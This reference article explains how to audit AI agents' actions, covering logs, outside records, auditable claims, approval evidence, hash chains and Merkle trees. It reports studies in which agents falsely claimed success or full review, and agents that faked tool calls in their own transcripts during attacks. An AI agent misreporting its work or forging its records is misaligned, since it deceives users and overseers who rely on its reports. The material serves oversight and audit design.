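# Verifying and auditing what AI agents do: trust in verifiers and the cost of records

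## What it means to audit an AI agent's actions

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by using software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Agents edit files, query databases, make payments and send email. One run can last for hours or days, usually with nobody watching. Auditing an agent's actions means working out afterwards, from evidence, what the agent did, whether it followed the rules that applied to it, and who or what was responsible for the result.

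Much of this work predates AI agents. Accountants check a company's statements against its ledgers and its bank's records, and security staff read computer logs after a break-in. Auditing an agent differs in who writes the account. A language model only produces text, so a second program, the **harness**, passes messages to the model, carries out its requests to act and usually writes the record of the run. Each request to act, such as running a command or sending an email, is a **tool call**. The organisation that runs the agent, its **operator**, usually keeps the record, and the agent itself writes the summary that its user reads.

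Suppose an office manager asks an agent to email the March invoice to a customer. The agent replies, "Done. I've emailed the invoice." A week later, the manager finds the message in the Drafts folder, correctly addressed, with the invoice attached. A practical guide to checking office agents from the Lebanese news site Libnanews distinguishes between drafting an email, requesting that it be sent and actually sending it, and advises readers to look for proof of each in the mail system. Even a message in the Sent folder does not prove that the customer's server accepted it.

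### Why "done" is not evidence

An AI agent's final report can be false. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what customer-service agents told customers with the databases the agents were supposed to change. In one case, an airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Among failed runs, 45% in the airline setting and 47% in the retail setting ended in a false claim of success. Most runs succeeded, however, so false claims occurred in 616 of all 9,876 runs, or about 6%. The agents' claims of success were usually true, but customers had no ready way to tell which were false.

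The reports were much worse on longer work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files. They used the record of tool calls to check which files each agent had opened. The test was lenient because a file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the record. Even so, agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

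Smyth and colleagues built these jobs to strain an agent's thoroughness, so the rates are weak evidence about a short errand like the invoice. But within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more candid about gaps in their work than the weaker ones, which is a reason to doubt that the next release will fix the problem. Agents that control robots show a similar pattern. In *RUIBench* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes, and its rival Codex did so in 70.9%, often when the failure was visible on camera. A robot can also perform each movement correctly and still fail at the task. Likewise, the invoice agent may have saved a good draft and still failed at its task.

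All of this can happen without the agent lying. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training may reward work that looks finished. An auditor does not have to determine the agent's motive. The report is a claim, and it is useful because it gives the manager something definite to look for in the mailbox.

### The path of a tool call

The evidence lies along the route that a request takes from the model to the outside world. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes this route for one common standard that connects models to other software. For the invoice, the route is as follows.

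1. The harness asks a tool server, a program that offers functions such as "send email", what tools it has. The server returns the name of each tool, a description and the format of the arguments it takes. The harness passes these to the model along with the manager's request. The company that hosts the model could keep a copy of everything it receives.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments: the customer's address, the text, the attachment. Nothing has happened yet outside the model. Both the model's host and the harness can record the reply.
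3. The harness decides what to do with the reply. It may reject it as malformed, ask a person to confirm it, or pass it on. The specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a call, but does not make this compulsory. The harness can record the decision. If a separate authorisation server issues permissions, that server can record what it granted.
4. The harness sends the request to the tool server, which validates the arguments and acts on them. The server can record the request as it arrived. Model Context Protocol's software kit for the Python language traces every message by default, although the July 2026 specification retires the protocol's own logging feature and puts nothing in its place.
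5. The firm's mail gateway delivers the message or refuses it, and can write its own delivery log. This is the first point at which an email has actually gone anywhere.
6. The tool server returns a result, with a flag if something went wrong, and the harness hands the result to the model. The model then makes another call or writes its final report.

The **log** is the record that the agent's own harness or operator writes. An **outside record** covers the same actions but comes from something that neither the agent nor its harness controls, such as the gateway's delivery log. With both, the manager can distinguish explanations that look identical from the Drafts folder. If the agent only called a tool that saves drafts, the log shows that call and the gateway has no record of the message. If the gateway refused the message, its delivery log shows the refusal. If the harness rejected the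 request to send at step 3, the request never reached the tool server, and only the harness and the model's host ever had it.

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that last case in SWE-agent, a popular harness that can take only one tool call at a time. If the model's reply contains three calls, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and prompts the model to send just one. Neither the rejected reply nor the rejection is logged. Every entry in the resulting log is true, and the log has **integrity**, meaning that nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries since the harness wrote them. But it lacks **completeness**, which requires that every relevant action be recorded.

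A harness can omit anything from its own log, but it has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues therefore place an outside recorder at those two points. When the tool is a remote service, another party already receives the call. When the tool is a command line on the same machine, no other party is involved, so the outside record has to come from the sandbox (the closed environment in which the agent runs). Agents can also corrupt a log. Some of the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 faked tool calls in their own transcripts.

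*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the outside service should normally each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. The service would record each request "as observed at the boundary, not as reported by the Agent". The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, and it has no formal standing there.

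### Accountability, auditability and auditing

An audit needs both records and someone to check them. A **verifier** is any person, program or AI model that checks an agent's actions or the records of them, and an **auditor** is a verifier that gives a judgement on a stated claim for others to rely on. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask what such a judgement needs. In their example, an agent reads customer records, queries an outside service and emails the result. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

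The paper distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. *Accountability*, the goal, means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility if it did not. A system has *auditability* when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for that purpose. *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central thesis is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is almost true by definition here, although in ordinary speech a firm can be accountable for a leak that nobody can reconstruct. The paper's account of what auditability consists of is more useful.

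According to Nian and colleagues, a defensible verdict has five parts: the action (*s*), its context (*c*), the finding of compliance or violation (*ν*), the responsible party (*r*), and the protection on the evidence (*σ*). Each part needs its own condition, and these conditions are their five dimensions.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Measures | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (*s*) | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the needed details that survive for each | The log shows a database call without the query or the answer |
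| Lifecycle coverage (*c*) | In what context? | Share of the run's phases in the record; amount of the run that falls in missing phases | The log shows the email but omits an earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability (*ν*) | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and its discovery | A rule requires approval, and the log has no field for approvals |
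| Responsibility attribution (*r*) | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | The log names the agent that acted, without the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity (*σ*) | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Four grades, from no protection to digital signatures; time needed to verify | An administrator can edit the log without leaving a trace |

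Coverage and fidelity reveal different faults in a log. Suppose a run has ten relevant actions and the log records eight of them. Coverage is 8/10, or 0.8. If an auditor needs five details of each action but every entry keeps only two, fidelity, averaged over the recorded actions, is 2/5, or 0.4. The auditor may be unable to tell who received what, even though the log covers most of the actions.

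An auditor may find that an agent complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the record lacks the details needed to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that appears in none of the relevant entries, the record cannot settle whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains. They limit this claim to rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval", which excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

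The denominator of the coverage measure is the number of relevant actions that really took place, which an auditor cannot determine from the log alone. If ten actions took place but the log shows only eight, an auditor who has only the log has no reason to suspect that two are missing. Checking completeness, which this scheme splits between the first two dimensions, therefore requires an outside record or some other independent count, and stronger signatures do not help. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal proof that five dimensions are enough, no guidance on what scores to require, and no example of a full audit from start to finish.

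### Checks before, during and after a run

The same paper sorts the available mechanisms by when they work, into *detect*, *enforce* and *recover*. It illustrates each with a tool that the paper's own authors built, so other groups have yet to confirm the results.

*Detect* covers checks before deployment, when there is only code and configuration to read. A scanner called Agent Audit examined six open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 64% of them in a category consisting mostly of tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Checks at this stage can prevent a great deal of misuse, since an agent without permission to send email through a given tool cannot misuse that permission. They cannot prevent the misuse of a permission that the task needs. They also cannot establish what an agent did, which requires a run record, because configuration shows only what the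 agent could do (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*).

Even the narrower question of whether an agent has more permissions than it needs is hard to answer. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored automated checkers on 1,187 configurations from 0 to 1, penalising them both for missing excess permissions and for flagging needed ones. The best checker, an AI model, scored 0.695, while simply flagging every permission as excessive scores 0.60.

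*Enforce* covers checks during a run. Aegis, a gate between the model's request and its execution (step 3 on the invoice's path), allows each call, blocks it, or holds it for a person. It stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, a **detection rate** of 100%, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, its **false-alarm rate**. It also signs a record of every decision. Checking and signing together delay a call by only a few milliseconds. However, stopping 48 known attacks is weak evidence that Aegis would stop an attacker who studied it first, and it can't stop calls that bypass it.

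Some checks during a run only monitor the log as it grows. Such a monitor can stop the next step, but it cannot recall an email that has already been sent. It must also assess the run before the outcome is known. In *CatchBench*, the best early-warning method scored 0.82 on coding runs and 0.65 on customer-service runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Recover* covers checks made after an action to explain it, repair the damage and prevent a repeat. Normally the auditor works from surviving logs. For cases without them, Nian and colleagues describe a method that slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, so that whoever holds the key can later tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. This helps establish responsibility, but it would not tell the office manager whether the invoice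 went out. Later analysis cannot restore a detail that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

Reading the finished record of each run also helps less than one might expect. The best methods in *CatchBench* scored 0.85 on coding and 0.67 on customer service this way, barely above the early-warning figures. A poor score alone does not show whether the record had too little detail or the method was too weak, so it leaves unclear whether to record more or improve the checking.

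### Two questions about verifiers and records

Suppose the manager's firm installs a program that compares the agent's log with the mail gateway's every night. The firm no longer has to trust the agent's log of external email, but it does have to trust the gateway, the staff who administer it, and the comparison program. A verifier's **trusted base** is everything that must work correctly and honestly for its result to be right. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a design in which the auditor does not have to trust the agent at all, but they concede that it fails if a service refuses to record what happened at its boundary, or if the operators of all the roles collude.

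Some evidence suggests that a second party helps. In the telecom part of Advani's data, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of things, only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Telecom tasks may differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, and Advani asks for more such settings to be studied before anyone credits the second party with the difference. The first question for the rest of this reference is whether adding a verifier reduces the trust an audit requires or moves it to another system.

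The other question is how much recording and checking is worthwhile. Every party that handles a tool call could keep everything it sees, and the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be capable of automatic logging. But full records take up storage, expose names and confidential business, and are of little use until somebody spends time or computing power reading them. Libnanews thinks three items are often enough for a small office: a copy of the starting state, the receipt or version that the application recorded, and a list of exceptions to review. Those would have revealed the unsent invoice the same day. An agent that spends a week making payments through a dozen services needs much more extensive records.

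## Turning a statement about an agent into a claim that can be checked

Which records an operator should keep depends on what somebody will later want to establish. Firms describe their agents in sentences such as "a person approves every external email", which may appear in a product manual, an answer to a prospective customer and an incident report. An auditor could not test this sentence as it stands, because it leaves unclear whether approving a batch of ten emails counts as approving each one, whether clicking "OK" in a chat window counts, which months are covered, and where the approvals can be found.

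Zhao proposes settling such questions before anyone opens a log. A claim about an agent is **auditable** when whoever makes it has fixed four things:

1. the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, including its version;
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers;
3. the records that would test the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them;
4. the decision rule, which turns what the auditor finds into a verdict.

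The writers matter because how far an auditor can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it. The timing matters because a firm that has already found an awkward email can decide that the recipient was not really external, or that a click in a chat window counted as approval. The idea comes from ISAE 3000, an international standard for accountants who check statements other than financial accounts. Before accepting such a job, the accountant asks whether suitable criteria exist for judging the statement and whether the evidence is obtainable. *SAAEPS 1*, issued by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, is meant to help accountants with these preconditions when they check sustainability reports.

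In Zhao's example, a firm runs an agent that reads the documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them to people. The firm's statement becomes the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under P-7, each such email needs a **grant**, a permission from the firm's authorisation server that names the recipient and identifies the attachment by its **hash**. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out, and permissions the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant can list several documents for one recipient.

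The auditor needs three logs to test this claim. The agent writes its own log. The authorisation server logs the grants, and the firm's identity team exports that log. The mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment, and the IT department exports its log. The new claim is much narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments, and a single click could satisfy it for fifty documents going to the same person. Both facts might surprise a customer who had read only the original sentence.

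The decision rule allows three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an agent's action within the claim's scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something was missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. The claim is *supported* if every action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured them all. In every other case the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Nian and colleagues allowed for undecidable verdicts on single actions. A claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no action is missing from the count.

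### One claim in five states of evidence

Zhao constructed the records in this example for teaching, without running an agent, and has not tested the method on real audits. The example shows how the method handles evidence but does not measure how often agents send email without approval.

An auditor who has only the agent's configuration can see that it includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves a single outside lawyer. The agent therefore has more freedom than it needs, but without a record of the runs, the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

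A workflow can also have an approval step and still go ahead after a refusal. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) replayed 59 publicly shared workflows built with the automation tool n8n, each with an approval step, and set the person's answer to "Reject". Four went ahead. One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post, all without checking the answer. The fourth took the branch for rejected requests and then set the status to "Approved". An auditor who looked only for an approval step would have passed all four. Deng and colleagues picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of the rate elsewhere.

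With the logs, the auditor can check an email of 4 March, labelled tx-19. The agent's log lists grant g-5531 for this email. According to the server's log, a user called Alvarez approved that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and the same hash. The agent logged the sending at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15, with a matching hash that it had computed itself. The three separately written records agree, so this email complied. The claim is true only if every other delivery in March matches in the same way.

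Two days later, the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. The agent's log has no reference to a grant for this email, tx-23, only a confirmation under Alvarez's account from the agent's own chat interface. The gateway delivered the email, and the server's log, which is complete for the time when a grant could have existed, has none that covers it. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March. Alvarez may well have clicked the button and wanted the email to go, but P-7 requires a grant. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft framework for how agents obtain permissions, also distinguishes confirmations from grants. Under that draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorisation server.

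A third email, tx-31, has no grant in the agent's log and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. These gaps don't show that the email lacked approval, so whether it was a violation is undecidable. The lost log is a separate finding about how the firm keeps records. An algorithm in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* checks as much of a policy as the current log allows and returns the part that remains, so an auditor who used it could continue the check if the missing log were found.

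The last state can arise even when the agent's log passes every check on it. Here the log has a valid signature and hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before. But the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email either, but that would contradict the claim only if the agent sent the email, which nobody has established. The claim stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The gateway could have provided that record by logging which program connected to it.

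### Why identical records leave the verdict open

Zhao backs the method with a small formal model. The *audited party* is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may omit actions, but it never records one it did not take. *Independent writers*, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. If they record an approval from a signed-in account, the approval came from the account's holder. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the records it left. A decision rule is *sound* if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

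In one world, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In another, it also sent *c*, which had no grant, and left *c* out of its log. If an auditor has only the agent's log, the records are the same in both worlds. The rule works from the records alone, so it has to return the same verdict in both. For the claim that every email the agent sent had a grant, "supported" would be wrong in the second world and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict has to be "undecidable". In symbols, with *R*(*w*) for the records that world *w* leaves behind and *V* for the rule, *R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂) implies *V*(*R*(*w*₁)) = *V*(*R*(*w*₂)). A more careful auditor or a more capable AI model could do no better with the same log.

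The same reasoning applies when a log includes every action but lacks the right kind of detail. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, gives the example of two agents at one firm. One is allowed to read confidential papers about a deal, and the other is allowed to message the trading desk. There was a breach if information from the papers reached the desk, but a list of actions and times could look the same either way. To settle the question, the records would have to link the message to the documents it drew on, and mark which documents were confidential and which recipients were traders. Janssen has planned an experiment in which panels of experts would try to answer such questions from different kinds of record, but has not reported results.

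### Coverage, approval and completeness

The lemma about identical records yields three conditions that an auditor's evidence must meet before a claim can count as supported.

One is coverage. No sound rule can return "supported" if, whatever else happened in March, the agent could have sent one more unapproved email without changing any independent record that the auditor reads. In any world where the claim is true, the agent could have sent such an email and left it out of its own log. The auditor would then see the same records but the claim would be false, so the lemma applies.

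Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation. A gateway that every external email must pass through can provide it. The auditor compares the gateway's log with the agent's, looking for deliveries that the agent did not log and logged emails that were never delivered. Accountants similarly trace confirmations from a company's customers and banks back to its books. The gateway's log must also have no missing entries. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what groups of agents do, numbers the entries for each channel in sequence, so that a missing entry leaves a visible gap. That works only for channels that someone monitors. If the document agent could reach a private webmail account, the gateway's log could have every number in order and still miss an email.

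Approvals also need independent evidence, and that evidence has to include the details of the action. If no independent record shows that a person approved a particular email, with its recipient and attachment, the records could be identical even if nobody had approved it. If the server's log showed only that Alvarez had approved "an email", an auditor could not tell whether Alvarez had agreed to write to the lawyer or to the press.

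European bank customers already use approvals of this kind. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), when a bank has to apply strong authentication to an online payment, the code that approves it must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. For a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total and the listed payees. By contrast, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and a function of the agent toolkit LangChain among systems that tie approval to the tool rather than to the exact command. *AI-Auth*'s minimum list of audit fields includes the action requested but not its arguments, so a log could satisfy that list without showing who received an email.

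Even an approval with the right amount and payee can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In banking tests with the agent toolkit Agno, Deng and colleagues had a person approve a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the reserve. The transfer still went through in all four runs with each of three models. In other runs, the person withdrew a transfer and approved a different one, but the software carried out the withdrawn transfer before it processed the change. An auditor therefore has to check both what an approval covered and whether it was still valid when the agent used it.

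Zhao argues against having a person approve every action separately, because a steady stream of requests may encourage people to accept whatever the machine proposes. Approving a defined batch of actions at once is just as easy to check afterwards.

The remaining condition is completeness, which an auditor has to test separately from integrity. Signatures and hash chains can help show that nobody has changed the entries in a log. So can a **checkpoint**, a hash that summarises the log at one moment and that the log's owner deposits with someone else. But if an email was never logged, the signed entries and the checkpoint computed from them still verify. Dai and colleagues found the same in practice, when a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications and an outside log caught all of them.

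### Refuting a claim is easier than supporting it

To disprove the March claim, an auditor needs proof that the agent sent one particular email and a complete log of grants in which none covers that email. Those records are enough to show that the claim is false, even if the gateway's log for the rest of the month is lost. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have exposed any violation.

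A firm with thorough records risks having its claim contradicted, while a firm with poor ones will usually get "undecidable", which sounds better. Firms therefore have an incentive to keep poor records unless customers treat "undecidable" as a failure by the firm that made the claim. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information.

The rule is also stricter than an ordinary audit. One unapproved email contradicts the claim, whether the agent sent ten emails that month or ten thousand. Accountants ask whether an error is large enough to matter and often test only a sample, but Zhao adopts neither practice. A firm that expects a few failures would do better to claim a failure rate instead, which would need a different decision rule.

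### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the agent's side omits actions but never invents them. Real agents do invent actions, as some of those that attacked Hugging Face did. People falsify records too. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues doing so. An entry can also be false without anyone being dishonest, as when the n8n workflow wrote "Approved" after a rejection.

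Zhao's argument is vulnerable to invented actions but not to invented approvals, because it never relies on the audited party's word for an approval. If the agent's log contains an email that the agent never sent, an auditor who accepts the entry and finds no grant for it will declare a true claim contradicted. Requiring a matching delivery at the gateway removes most of this danger, but even the verdict on tx-23 depends on the agent's log to show who sent the email. People may use the agent's account too, so the gateway shows only that the email left the account. If the agent's entry could be false, a colleague might have sent the email by hand, and tx-23 would become as undecidable as the unlogged fourth email.

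Only evidence from outside a record can show that the record is true. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a participant's signature on its own record commits the participant to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. Automated checks of a record's format are weaker still. Brandes made 164 versions of three invented decision records, each version with a single defect, and ran a standard format check on them. The check rejected every version with a required field deleted and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the scope were all blank.

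The assumption that outside writers are accurate can fail in several ways, with different results:

- If the gateway misses a delivery, an unapproved email disappears from view and the auditor may support a false claim.
- If the authorisation server loses a grant without anyone noticing, the auditor may contradict a true one.
- If the agent can operate Alvarez's signed-in browser, it may be able to approve its own grants. The server's log would then be right about the account and wrong about the person.

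The existing international standard on audit evidence already requires auditors to consider how reliable their information is, even when it comes from an external source, as KPMG (2023) notes in its comments on proposed changes to the standard. The same caution applies to designs that rely heavily on outsiders. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt with its own key, which neither the agent nor its operator holds, so that the agent could not forge receipts. But anyone who stole a service's key could forge them, and if every service colluded with the operator, they could fabricate a history without being detected. A set of valid receipts may also be incomplete, and Figuera concedes that services currently have no reason to issue them.

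Whether a log is independent also depends on whom the reader suspects. In the example, the gateway and the authorisation server are independent of the team that runs the agent, but they belong to the same firm. That may satisfy the firm's head of compliance. A customer who distrusts the whole firm has to count the IT department and the identity team as part of the audited party. For that customer, none of the three logs is independent, so by the coverage argument they cannot support the claim, however well they agree.

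The three conditions remain minimum requirements even if we drop an assumption. With fewer assumptions, more histories could have produced the same records, which can change a verdict from "supported" or "contradicted" to "undecidable", but not the reverse. But every definite verdict depends on somebody's log being accurate.

### What no record settles

Some questions remain unanswered even when the records are complete and accurate. Zhao examines six claims that operators commonly make and gives the limit of each.

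| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Identifiers in the run's records for the model, tools and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| "Every external action is logged" | The agent's log matches, in both directions, an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
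| "A person approves every external transmission" | For each action, a user-approved grant that covers its details and was valid at the time | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
| "The agent follows policy P" | The policy text in force, applied to the records of actions and approvals | Rules that turn on meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" | Signatures and hash chain checked against a checkpoint that another party holds; comparison with an outside record | Whether tampering is impossible; events that no second record covers |
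| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches excess permissions" | The exact version tested; results for each data source beside a trivial baseline; a repeat run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The limit on approvals is the most troublesome, because the reason to ask a person is that they might notice something wrong. The server's log shows that Alvarez approved the grant for tx-19 three seconds before the agent logged the email, but it doesn't record whether Alvarez opened the attachment. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to over-trust them. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness.

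Records can establish some related facts. Janssen observes that a person's ability to intervene depends on having the authority to stop the action and enough time to use it. A log of actions usually contains neither fact, but an operator could record both. The operator could also record when a request appeared on the approver's screen and whether the approver opened any attached file. If someone approved a forty-page attachment one second after it appeared, an auditor could be fairly sure that nobody had read it first. A ten-minute delay would not show that the approver had read it, since they might have been doing something else.

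## Making a log that cannot be altered unnoticed

The auditor who checked the March emails relied on each log being unchanged since its entries were written. But an operator can usually change its own log. Cryptography cannot stop the owner of a file from editing or deleting it, though it can make the change visible to someone who holds the right evidence. Much of the design work is deciding who should hold that evidence.

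### A chain of hashes

Suppose an agent that pays bills logs five payments one morning, of $120, $45, $980, $62 and $310. In a **hash chain**, each entry's hash depends on the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. Real systems mostly use SHA-256, a standard function that produces 64 characters. This example uses a toy function that can be worked by hand. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the payment, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the function uses zero instead.

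| Entry | Payment | Working | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $120 | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 20 |
| 2 | $45 | 7 × 20 + 45 = 185 | 85 |
| 3 | $980 | 7 × 85 + 980 = 1575 | 75 |
| 4 | $62 | 7 × 75 + 62 = 587 | 87 |
| 5 | $310 | 7 × 87 + 310 = 919 | 19 |

Suppose someone now changes entry 3 to $98. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 85 + 98 = 693, so the hash should be 93, but the log has 75. If the forger replaces 75 with 93, the mismatch moves to entry 4, where 7 × 93 + 62 = 713 gives 13 and the log has 87. Changing 87 to 13 moves the mismatch to entry 5, where the hash should now be 01 instead of 19.

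The toy function is easy to cheat: changing $980 to $80 would leave the hash at 75, because only the last two digits count. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same hash. Even a trivial difference, such as a stray space, changes the SHA-256 hash, so a log format has to fix exactly how software turns an entry into bytes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft format for agents' logs, prescribes one such rule and forbids all others.

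### Rewriting the whole chain

The forger above now only has to change the last hash to 01. The log's hashes are then 20, 85, 93, 13 and 01, all of which are correct. An auditor who has only this file cannot distinguish it from the honest log of an agent that paid $98. Removing the latest entries is even easier. If the operator deletes entry 5, the other four already form a valid chain, and the log looks as if it never had a fifth entry.

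Digital signatures limit who can rewrite the log unnoticed. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder who can edit the file but lacks the private key cannot sign the new entries. The operator normally has the key, however, and can sign a false log as easily as a true one. *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens genomes designed by AI agents, acknowledges this limit in its own release. Because one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it, the chain can reveal accidental changes and tampering by people without administrator access, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

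The classic treatment of the problem is by Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. They wanted to protect old entries from an intruder who captures the recording machine along with its keys. In their scheme, which they had first set out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, the recorder shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it replaces the key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one:

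*A*ⱼ₊₁ = *H*(*A*ⱼ)

Because nobody can run a hash function backwards, an intruder who arrives after entry 5 finds the key for entry 6 but cannot work out the key that sealed entry 3. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every later one and check the whole log. The scheme depends on the recorder destroying its old keys. An operator who secretly copied the first key could rewrite the whole log, so the method protects an honest operator from intruders much better than it protects customers from a dishonest operator.

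### A checkpoint that someone else holds

A checkpoint lets the customer detect the forgery. Suppose that at noon, before the forgery, the operator sent the customer the number of entries in the log, five, and the last hash, 19. The forged log also has five entries, but its last hash is 01, so the customer knows that something changed. The customer can't tell from the checkpoint which entry changed or what it originally contained.

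The customer needs the count because the log grows. When the log has 500 entries, the customer can use the count to match 19 to entry 5. If the log ever has only four entries, the customer can also tell from the count that some have disappeared.

*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan that records agents' tool calls in a hash chain, works this way. It sends a count and a hash to a **witness**, a party that keeps checkpoints of a log. According to its documentation, a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. Kuan has an interest in that argument, since Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan intends to fund the work with a hosted witness service. The argument is still correct, because an operator that controls the witness can replace 19 with 01 there too.

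A checkpoint only protects entries that existed when the operator sent it. If the forger had acted at 11:55, the customer would have received 01 at noon, and the forged log would have matched it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, therefore suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in a high-risk deployment and one at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator.

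### Proving one entry with a tree

Checking a single entry against the end of a chain is laborious because the customer also has to work through every later entry. To confirm entry 3 against the hash 19, that means entries 4 and 5, but in a long log it could mean millions. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared a chain with their tree for a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was present might take 800 megabytes of data with a chain, but took 3 kilobytes with the tree.

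The structure they built on is the **Merkle tree**. The recorder hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, is left. For the five payments, the tree looks like this:

```
              root
             /    \
         h1234     h5
         /    \
      h12      h34
      /  \     /  \
     h1  h2   h3  h4
```

The fifth entry has no partner, so it joins at the top, as *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies for public logs of website certificates. The checkpoint now contains the root instead of the chain's last hash.

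To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the customer the entry and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5. The customer hashes the entry to get h3, then combines h3 with h4 to get h34, h12 with h34 to get h1234, and h1234 with h5 to get a root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the operator made the checkpoint. If the entry had said $98, h3 would have been different, and so would every hash above it.

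Using three hashes instead of the four other entries saves little, but the saving grows quickly as the log gets longer. With 100 entries, the first round of pairing leaves 50 hashes, and further rounds leave 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The customer needs at most one partner's hash for each of these seven rounds, so a proof takes at most seven hashes. Under the rule in *RFC 9162*, the last four of the 100 entries are on a shorter branch and need only four hashes. In general, the number of rounds for *n* entries is log₂ *n*, rounded up. Six rounds can cover only 2⁶ = 64 entries, so 100 entries need a seventh, and a million entries need 20.

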